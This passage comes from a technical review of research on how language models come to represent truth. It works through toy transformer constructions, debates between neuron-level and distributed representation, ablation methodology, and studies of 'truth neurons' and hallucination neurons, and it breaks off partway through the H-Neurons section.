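To test the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators labelled the factuality of each event mentioned. They kept the 71,274 mentions labelled certainly true or certainly false, from 2,913 articles. Of these, 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions had been scattered at random, both mentions would have been false in about 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%, so finding one false mention in an article raises the chance that another is false from about 2%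 to about 4%.

This is rather weak evidence for the hypothesis because labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is true. "The bridge did not collapse" presents the collapse as something that didn't happen, but the sentence may well be true. An article can contain several such denials without getting anything wrong.

Real text also contains other clues to its reliability, such as the formal style of an encyclopedia. To exclude these, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language in which every text has just four tokens:

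x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "The capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random. The two halves of a text are related only by whether they are true.

How much a network can lower its loss by keeping track of truth depends on ρ. The loss for a token to which it gave probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose that there are very many attributes, and that the network has learned all the right ones but doesn't use whether the first pair was true. At ρ = 0.5, its best prediction gives the right second attribute a probability of about one half. If the text is true, the loss is 1 bit, whereas a network that used the first pair could have had no loss. If the text is false,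 half of the probability has gone to an attribute that is no likelier than any other, so the loss is again 1 bit higher than necessary. Keeping track of truth therefore lowers the loss by 1 bit per text.

At ρ = 0.99, ignoring truth costs only 0.0145 bits in the 99% of texts that are true, but 6.64 bits in the rest. The average is about 0.08 bits. In general, the saving is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

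which is largest at ρ = 0.5. These figures assume that the truth of the first pair settles the truth of the second. In real text it only changes the odds, so the saving must be smaller.

### How a one-layer transformer separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues studied how a network with an incentive to track truth could do so, using a transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward layer. Each subject and attribute has one coordinate that marks it as an input and another that holds its score as the next token. Three more coordinates mark the position in the text. Attention is fixed so that every token seen so far contributes equally, and the network learns only what each token contributes. It adds the average contribution to the current token's state, normalises the result by scaling it to length 1, and then reads the scores for the next token.

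Write e for a token's input coordinate and u for its output coordinate. Let g(x) be the right attribute for subject x, and g⁻¹(y) the subject to which attribute y belongs. In simplified form, the contributions that emerge from training are

- from a subject x: −α e(x) + β u(g(x)),
- from an attribute y: α e(g⁻¹(y)) − β u(y),

where α and β are positive numbers. "France" contributes a negative amount to its own input coordinate and a positive amount to the score for "Paris". "Paris" does the reverse, contributing a positive amount to the input coordinate for "France" and a negative amount to the score for "Paris". When the two occur together, everything cancels. "Tokyo" instead contributes to the coordinates for "Japan" and "Tokyo", so after "France Tokyo" nothing cancels. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

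The numbers are easy to work out by hand if we set α = β = 1 and leave out the positional terms γ. The average at the attribute token has two contributions, so each is multiplied by one half.

| Coordinate | "France Paris" | Normalised | "France Tokyo" | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second position | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.577 |
| The attribute's own input | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Input for "France" | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.289 |
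| Input for "Japan" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.289 |
| Score for "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.289 |
| Score for "Tokyo" | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.289 |
| Squared length | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The position coordinate, which marks the second place in the text, is 1 for every pair before normalisation. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its length, so the coordinate becomes 1/√2 (0.707) for true pairs and 1/√3 (0.577) for false ones. A cut-off of 0.64 on this one unit therefore sorts every pair correctly, even though the unit was not reserved for truth.

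By the strict definition, the position coordinate is not a truth neuron. If an experimenter deletes it, the attribute's own input coordinate still has the same two values. Each attribute has a different input coordinate, but a probe can add these coordinates up and sort the pairs just as well. The network doesn't need the position coordinate for its next prediction, because after normalising the state it uses only the scores. So the position coordinate is selective and, within this tiny language, general, but it isn't necessary, sufficient or unique.

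Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe at the attribute token can separate true pairs from false ones. Before normalisation, the vectors for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" have the same sum as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". A linear probe must then give the two true pairs the same total score as the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false ones below it.

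With normalisation, a linear separator exists whenever true and false pairs differ in length, which they do if α and β are positive. In the example, the two values of the position coordinate are each 0.065 from their midpoint. The published formula for this margin gives 0.149 because it omits the factor of one half from averaging when calculating the lengths. This error doesn't affect whether a separator exists.

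The cancellation also changes what the network predicts. Suppose the next subject is "Italy", whose right attribute is "Rome". With the same values of α and β, the normalised score for "Rome" after "France Paris Italy" is 0.267, and every other token scores 0. After "France Tokyo Italy", "Rome" and "Paris" both score 0.236, because nothing has cancelled the contribution of "France" to the score for "Paris". The probability of "Rome" is then at most one half. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this construction a false pair always leads to such a tie, whereas after a true pair the right attribute has a clear lead.

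### Facts first, truth later

A network has to learn that "Paris" goes with "France" before it can mark "France Tokyo" as false, so we would expect it to learn the facts before it learns to separate true from false.

Ravfogel and colleagues observed this order in a less restricted version of the model, in which training also set the attention and the input coordinates. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At this stage it gave the right second attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first pair was false. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to tell true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the network began to give the right attribute a lower probability after a false pair.

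The probe again worked only after normalisation. In this version, each coordinate no longer stands for a single subject, attribute or position, so there is no position unit to read.

The second phase occurred only when the training data included some false texts. It began later when false texts were rarer, but it still occurred when only one text in a thousand was false. When every text was true, the network learned to attend only to the current token, which was enough for that data, and so lost the information needed to detect an error. The simpler network's fixed attention always included the first pair, and that network separated true from false even when trained only on true texts.

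The same order appeared in small transformers with feedforward layers, trained on English sentences about topics such as where people worked. Ravfogel and colleagues paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But the researchers trained each network on a single type of fact, so the experiment doesn't test whether the distinction would carry over to other types.

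### Evidence from larger models

In these experiments, the researchers had designed the data so that true statements occurred together. To see whether a model trained on ordinary text behaves similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B. They asked it to complete sentences about the languages people speak, after showing it either true or false sentences of the same type. The right answer was about 4.5 times more probable after two true sentences than after two false ones.

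This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that the model uses a general representation of truth. A model could also have detected that the preceding sentences named the wrong language and continued the pattern.

A steering experiment bears more directly on that question. A linear probe on the middle and later layers separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. At layer 11, Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false sentences from the average for true ones, then added three times the difference to every hidden state. This tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences. The direction given by that difference therefore affects the model's answers, at least for this type of fact. But the experiment used only sentences about languages, so the direction might represent something narrower than truth, such as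 a match between a person and a language.

They also examined Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Each test text contained four factual claims, the first three either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last claim correctly, how well a linear probe identified whether the first three were true, and how much more uncertain the model was after false claims.

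| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

This model's training shows signs of two phases. The model learned most of the facts by step 80,000, and its extra uncertainty after falsehoods kept growing after that. But the phases overlap a good deal, since the probe was already improving while the model was still learning many of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training.

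The mechanism also seems to be different in Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation there; it builds up gradually over many layers. The small transformer therefore proves that predicting text can produce a linear truth code, but not that large models produce theirs in the same way. They present the small transformer's mechanism as one possible route.

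### The most frequent attribute

The calculation does not depend on Paris being the capital of France. If most training texts paired "France" with "Tokyo", the same network would learn to produce the shorter vector for "France Tokyo" and would treat "France Paris" as the error. Ravfogel and colleagues use "truth" to mean whichever attribute occurs most often with a subject in training. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole construction. Bender and Koller allow that text contains a useful reflection of meaning, and the network may have learned only that.

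This definition works in the invented language because the errors are random. Even at ρ = 0.5, the wrong half of the texts spread their errors over all the attributes, so each subject's correct attribute is still by far the most common. People's errors are often more systematic. Suppose that half of all texts described the world correctly and the other half consistently swapped Paris and Tokyo. A network would predict better by tracking which kind of text it was reading, and a probe might separate the two kinds perfectly. But the two halves would be equally common and equally consistent, so learning to predict text would not favour the correct one.

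Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran an experiment close to this. He trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

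A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solution, and smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, so models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

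The usual measure would have made the models' preference for correct solutions look much stronger. It compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, and by that measure the 86-million-parameter models chose correctly 87.4% of the time when the errors were random. But a model that gives half of its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half over a dozen possible errors will rate the correct solution above each error, even though it has no overall preference between right and wrong.

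A consistent false rule didn't always do as well as the truth. In one version, where the rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He also measured the models' preferences between answers, not their hidden states, so a model without a preference might still have represented the correct and incorrect solutions differently.

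If training on text alone led a model to represent true and false statements differently, a probe trained on human labels could find the difference, but the labels would identify which side was true. For the model itself to favour that side, something else in its training would have to lead it to do so. The judgements of accuracy that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe could do this, though only on questions where the judges know the right answer.

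## Why truth need not sit in a single unit

A network that learns to separate true statements from false ones must represent the distinction, but training doesn't determine where. In the one-layer transformer, a threshold on a single coordinate sorted every pair, but other coordinates held the same information. A larger network could represent the distinction in one unit or spread it over thousands. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain represents information in single neurons or across many.

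### Grandmother cells and ensembles

The grandmother cell hypothesis, though serious, takes its name from a story that the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin made up for his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds brain cells that respond only to a mother, even in a photograph or a caricature. He cures a patient of an obsession with his mother by removing these cells, then moves on to grandmother cells. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Bowers's definition, in which each such neuron represents a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing others.

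The rival view is ensemble coding, in which a pattern of activity across many cells represents each thing. In the motor cortex, for example, each cell fires most when the arm moves in that cell's preferred direction. Adding up the preferred directions, each weighted by how fast its cell is firing, gives the direction of the actual movement, which no single cell gives on its own.

On the grandmother-cell view, one cell should respond to the grandmother in every form and to nothing else. An observer could tell from that cell alone whether she was present, and a person who lost it would no longer recognise her. On the ensemble view, a cell may respond to several things, so an observer has to read many cells, and losing one has little effect on recognition.

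In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients reported a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Other neurons probably responded to Aniston too, since electrodes reach only a tiny share of the brain's cells and the researchers would have been extraordinarily lucky to find the only one. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes such neurons as members of an assembly. A picture or a name activates part of the assembly, which then activates the rest.

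Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Barwich, in *The Value of Failure in Science*, judges that grandmother cells never succeeded as an explanation, and describes a move towards sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each thing. A commentary on the paper replies that a cell whose activity has a meaning of its own cannot be part of a population code. But a cell can have a clear meaning without being the only one that has it. Lettvin's fictional surgeon, for example, had to remove several thousand mother cells. A network could likewise have thousands of units that each separate true statements from false ones, and none of them would meet the uniqueness condition for a truth neuron.

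### One unit or many depends on the axes

In the earlier example with units A and B, neither unit sorted the four statements, but A − B did. Now describe the same hidden states with two new coordinates:

U = (A − B)/√2, V = (A + B)/√2.

Both true statements have U = 0.71 and both false ones have U = −0.71. V is 4.95 for the statements about Paris and 2.12 for those about penguins. So U is a perfect truth unit and V a perfect topic unit, although the hidden states haven't changed. Any direction becomes a single coordinate if we rotate the axes so that one of them lines up with it.

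Whether truth sits in one unit or many is therefore a real question only if some axes play a special role in the network. In the residual stream, they largely don't. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix of learned weights. If we rotate the stream and adjust all these matrices to match, the coordinates change but the network's outputs don't, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves.

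Elhage and his co-authors checked this on models with 200 million parameters, using a form of normalisation that doesn't depend on the axes. Randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as ordinary ones. If the network has no reason to prefer any axis, a feature should lie in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates, or 1/64 when d is 4,096.

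The axes of a real residual stream are not entirely arbitrary. In a typical layer of the original model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if every feature pointed in a random direction. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate them back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Adam thus favours certain axes that the network doesn't need. These experiments did not establish what the extreme values represent.

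The direction of a feature also seems to vary from one training run to the next. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two 12-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. After he aligned the directions the models used to read off predictions, the axes along which they represented concepts were still about 90° apart, as unrelated axes would be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes the general hypothesis that separately trained copies of a transformer compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If that is right, finding that a residual coordinate tracks truth in one model would not be evidence that the same coordinate does so in the other.

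Feedforward units are different because the function g acts on each of them separately. Suppose g turns negative numbers into zero, and two units have the values (1, −1). Applying g gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which g leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the units' axes are not interchangeable with other axes.

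Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters. They looked for the smallest set of units that Llama 3.1 8B needed to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents", with all other units fixed at their averages. Sets of feedforward units were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the same layers' outputs, where g no longer acts. With a better method of ranking the units, about 200 were enough for near-perfect results, counting a unit separately at each token. This makes individual feedforward units a sensible place to look for a truth neuron, but even a choice between singular and plural took many of them.

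### More features than units

Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The argument from superposition is that a network predicts better if it represents more features than it has units, and that some features must then share units because there are too few for each to have its own.

The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one unit h. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, and store them as

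h = x₁ − x₂.

Later layers can recover x₁ by replacing negative values of h with zero, and x₂ by doing the same to −h. This works unless the two features occur together, in which case h is 0 and both are lost. If each feature is independently present in 1% of texts, they occur together in one text in 10,000, or about one in 200 of the texts that contain either. Training might well produce this arrangement despite the errors, because it lets the network represent a second feature.

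Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When the features were always present, a network kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. A purely linear network never stored features this way because it couldn't filter out the interference between them.

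These results make the argument weaker for truth than for most features. Sharing units does little harm for features that seldom occur, such as a mention of a particular town, but every factual statement is either true or false. A feature that common should be among the last to share units, provided that it is important. Truth may not be important, since tracking it helps the network little when nearly all texts are true. The argument also shows only that some features must share units, not that truth is one of them.

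Polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often cite superposition to explain such neurons, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when features lie at right angles to each other but not along the axes of the neurons. Units A and B each respond to both truth and topic, even though representing two features in two dimensions doesn't require superposition.

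In late 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons mix fewer unrelated functions than most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata disputes that superposition caused the famous polysemantic neurons in image models. He treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

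inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that the proportion is misleading. With the same limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token and the largest about 286,000. These totals cover everything a model does with a token, so they don't tell us how many neurons any one feature needs.

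A neuron can have a clear function and still share it with other neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, which supports the view that neurons are readable. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. So even if Cammarata is right about polysemantic neurons, truth could be spread across many neurons that are each easy to interpret.

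### Copies that cost nothing

A network may also represent the same information more than once. Training rewards good predictions, and a unit that duplicates another doesn't make predictions worse. Duplicates can therefore persist, as long as they have few other drawbacks.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, might seem to discourage copies, but it need not. Take a unit with a positive input weight a and an output weight b, and let g turn negative numbers into zero. For a positive input x, it contributes abx. Now replace it with k copies whose weights are a/√k and b/√k. Each contributes abx/k, so the total is still abx. The penalty is

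k(a²/k + b²/k) = a² + b²,

which is what the single unit cost. For units of this kind, neither the prediction error nor the penalty favours one unit over a thousand.

Redundant copies take up units that the network could use for something else. The argument from redundancy therefore assumes that the network has spare units, while the argument from superposition assumes that it has too few. A network could still use both redundancy and superposition by storing copies in overlapping directions. But the support from one argument can't simply be added to the support from the other, and how much weight each deserves depends on the model.

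Trained models seem to contain a good deal of redundancy. When Donnelly and Roegiest withheld the sentiment unit from their classifier, it did just as well with the remaining units. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer while a model recalls a fact increases another layer's contribution. This is puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a layer, and the paper comments that the ability to compensate looks like a waste of parameters.

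### A signal spread over 4,096 coordinates

A calculation shows how little a single unit can reveal. Suppose that a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Along one direction, the averages for true and false statements are 4 apart, and the direction gives every coordinate equal weight. Each coordinate then has a difference of 4/√4096 = 0.0625. If k coordinates remain, the difference along the best direction is

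δ = 4√(k/4096),

and the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value.

| Coordinates kept | Difference δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.998 |
| 4,095 | 3.9995 | 0.998 |
| 2,048 | 2.83 | 0.977 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.921 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.518 |

A probe that reads all the coordinates is almost perfect, while one that reads a single coordinate is barely better than chance. An experimenter who deleted the coordinates one at a time would see almost no effect in any of the 4,096 results, and might conclude that the network doesn't represent truth. Deleting half of the coordinates at once would still leave an AUROC of about 0.98, but subtracting the one direction would reduce it to 0.5.

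Rotating the same hidden states to put this direction on the first axis would give the first coordinate an AUROC of 0.998 and all the others 0.5. Deleting the first coordinate would then remove the distinction completely.

In a small sample, one unit can also look better than the rest by chance. With 500 true and 500 false statements, chance moves a coordinate's measured AUROC by about 0.018 in either direction. The best of the 4,096 coordinates would typically score about 0.58, even though all of them are equally informative. Researchers who select a unit for its score should therefore measure it again on new statements.

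The example is idealised because real units share some of their noise, which reduces the benefit of combining them, and real features may be less evenly spread. A unit can then be very informative but still dispensable. If half of the difference lay in one unit, that unit alone would have a difference of 2 and an AUROC of 0.921, but deleting it would leave a difference of √(16 − 4) = 3.46 in the other coordinates, for an AUROC of 0.993.

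### What ablation can show

A unit may contribute to a model's output even if deleting it has no effect. It may be one of thousands of small contributors, or other components may make up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

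Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes a model did better after a head was removed. Part of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the hidden state, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head directly contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head raises the scaling by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. They estimated that normalisation might account for 30% of the repair. Some of the rest came from neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's output and stop doing so when that output disappears.

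Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more general account. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons with a strong influence on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal on a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later neuron r to the verdict was roughly

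E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

They call a neuron with negative γ_r a counterweight. For instance, if own_r = 1 and γ_r = −2, the neuron contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the verdict, and +1 when the core's signal is removed. An experimenter who compared only these two states might think a backup had switched on, even though the neuron followed the same rule in both.

The data fit this account fairly well. Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of λ also predicted the results at settings in between. But the researchers had chosen directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other directions. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing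 and Nanda's estimate for attention heads in ordinary text.

The λ scale also shows why setting a unit to zero is a poor way to remove its signal. Suppose a unit is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, which makes the neutral value 2. Zero lies beyond the value for the false statement, so zeroing the unit pushes the model towards judging both statements false. Accuracy would fall on true statements only. Researchers should therefore report results for true and false statements separately.

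A large effect may reflect general damage, so it should be compared with the effect of an equally large random change. Oskin rotated part of the attention layers' signal towards the directions the model uses to make its predictions. A 10° rotation did 64 times as much damage as random rotations of the same size, and a 20° rotation did 84 times as much. At 40° the ratio fell to 16, because a rotation that large harmed the model in any direction.

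Random comparison units should match the candidate units in layer, number and strength of activation. Strength matters because, as Tigges and colleagues found, a model can lose most of its weak activations with little harm. A random set not matched for strength would consist mainly of weakly active units, and nearly any strongly active set would look important beside it.

Researchers also need to test the damaged model on unrelated tasks. If it can no longer choose between "is" and "are", its failure to judge statements may have nothing to do with truth. One useful test is to ask the model to copy "True" or "False" from the prompt, which requires the same answer words but no judgement. If the damaged unit only helped to produce those words, the model would fail this test too.

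Finally, researchers need to look for substitutes, other units whose values rise and fall with the candidate's. If ablating a substitute alone does as much harm as ablating the candidate, the candidate isn't uniquely important. If ablating either one does nothing but ablating both destroys the distinction between true and false, either unit can preserve it without the other. Testing every combination is impractical, since 4,096 units form more than eight million pairs, but measured correlations can narrow the search. Ablating a whole direction avoids some of this work, though copies of the information may remain in other directions or later layers.

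### Single units can still carry abstract features

None of this rules out a truth neuron. In 2017, Radford and colleagues described a sentiment unit that nobody had designed and that sorted reviews about as well as a classifier using the whole network. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons in image models that respond to famous people and to emotions. So training can put an abstract feature largely in one neuron, even if the same information also exists elsewhere.

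A network could easily build such a unit for truth. A feedforward unit computes g(x · w_u), and its input weights w_u can point in any direction. If they pointed along the truth direction in the example above, the unit would combine the tiny differences from all 4,096 coordinates and separate the statements almost as well as the full probe. But the original signal would remain in the residual stream, so later layers could still use it without this unit.

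In the current evidence, the core neurons identified by Ahmad and colleagues come closest to a truth neuron. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the core was a single neuron. The researchers added the margin for "True" on true statements to the margin for "False" on false ones. Replacing the neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement reduced this total from 7.78 to 3.67, a fall of 53%. In the other three models, the core was a pair of neurons and the fall was between 54% and 57%.

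They conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect. That overstates its share, because the swap reverses the neuron's signal as well as removing it. If contributions simply add up, swapping a neuron that carried the whole verdict would turn 7.78 into −7.78, a fall of 200%, so the neuron in Llama carries about a quarter. The total also stayed well above zero after the swap, so swapping this neuron alone didn't reverse the verdict on average. The neuron may help to express a verdict that other parts of the network have reached, since the task called for the words "True" and "False" and the researchers selected neurons that promote or suppress such words. A quarter is still remarkable for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands. Axes, superposition and redundancy explain why a network could manage without a truth neuron, but only experiments can establish whether a given model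 has one.

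## Searches for individual truth and hallucination neurons

Some researchers look for neurons that help a model pick true answers, and others look for neurons that are unusually active when it makes answers up. Both searches have found small sets of neurons that predict or affect a model's accuracy. Whether any of these is a truth neuron depends on what the neurons respond to and whether the model needs them.

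### Neurons that favour the right answer

In *Truth Neurons*, Li and colleagues gave six models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each question, the models had to choose between one right and one wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order, and reply with the letter. They chose this format because a simple set of rules that ignored the questions could score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version.

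They measured each neuron's contribution with a method called integrated gradients. It compares the neuron's value on the actual prompt, n, with its value on a baseline input, n₀. The calculation moves the value from n₀ to n in small steps (20 in this case) and records at each step how fast the probability f of an answer is changing. Then

attribution = (n − n₀) × (average of ∂f/∂n between n₀ and n).

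If only that neuron changes, its attribution equals the total change in f. Measuring the rate of change only at n could miss a large contribution, because the probability may already have levelled off there.

A neuron's attribution difference is its attribution for the right letter minus its attribution for the wrong letter. For example, moving a neuron from its baseline value to its actual value might raise the probability of the right letter from 0.5 to 0.6 and lower that of the wrong letter from 0.5 to 0.4. The attributions are then 0.1 and −0.1, and the difference is 0.2.

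Li and colleagues then filtered the neurons, using only the questions that the model answered correctly, since a model that gets a question wrong may not know the answer. They kept neurons that reached a set percentage of the highest score in the model on at least 40% of the questions. Finally, to guard against neurons that look good only by chance, they selected neurons on one half of the questions and used the other half to test whether the average attribution difference was above zero.

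The method can mistake a neuron that affects the format of the answer for one that favours truth. Suppose a neuron makes the model more likely to reply with a letter rather than some other word, raising the right letter's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and the wrong one's from 0.2 to 0.3. The right letter is still twice as probable as the wrong one, so the model's preference hasn't changed, but the attribution difference is 0.1. The model answered all the retained questions correctly, so the right letter always starts out more probable, and any neuron of this kind will seem to favour truth.

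### How far accuracy fell

Li and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting them to zero, and zeroed an equal number of random neurons for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show accuracy on two other tests, TriviaQA and MMLU, before and after zeroing the selected neurons. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which they also converted to two options, and MMLU is a four-option test of academic knowledge.

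| Model | Neurons zeroed | TruthfulQA, intact | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons zeroed | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
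| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so some of the drops are more serious than they look. Llama-3.2-3B lost fewer than six points, but that was its entire advantage over guessing. The same is true of Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B.

Llama-3.1-8B ended up well below 50%, which is harder to explain, because a model that had only lost the distinction between true and false would score about 50%. The zeroed model may have chosen popular misconceptions more often, since TruthfulQA uses these as its wrong answers. Alternatively, zero may lie beyond these neurons' neutral values, so that zeroing them pushed the model towards the wrong option.

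OLMo-2-7B was already guessing before the experimenters changed any neurons, so many of its correct answers must have been lucky. If it usually replied A, for instance, the retained questions would mostly be those where A was right, and the method would have selected neurons that favour the letter A. Zeroing the 655 selected neurons made almost no difference on TruthfulQA, but reduced the model's MMLU score to nearly the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The neurons evidently matter for answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little reason to connect them with truth.

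Another problem is that Li and colleagues set the threshold for selecting neurons by hand for each model. They started at 20% and adjusted it until accuracy fell noticeably while the model could still follow instructions, ending with values from 1% to 25%. They thus chose the threshold partly because it lowered accuracy, but did not tune the random neurons in the same way. They also drew the random neurons uniformly from the whole network, so most were probably less active than the selected ones. For TriviaQA and MMLU, they compared the results only with those of the intact model.

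Some evidence suggests that the neurons are general. The effect on TruthfulQA was similar across most categories of question, though weaker for questions about easily confused people, and accuracy on the other two tests fell in 11 of 12 cases. Neurons that represent truth could produce this pattern, but so could neurons that help the model read the question or compare the options, and those might have much the same value whichever answer was right. Li and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on the answer and didn't test whether any single neuron's value separates true from false.

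### Neurons that predict fabrication

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity reveals that a model is making up an answer. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions, this time without answer options. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer, such as a name, and left out surrounding words such as "The answer is".

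For each feedforward neuron, they calculated a contribution score. This is the length of the vector n_u v_u that the neuron adds to its layer's output, relative to the length of the whole output:

c_u = ‖n_u v_u‖ / ‖Σ n_u v_u‖.

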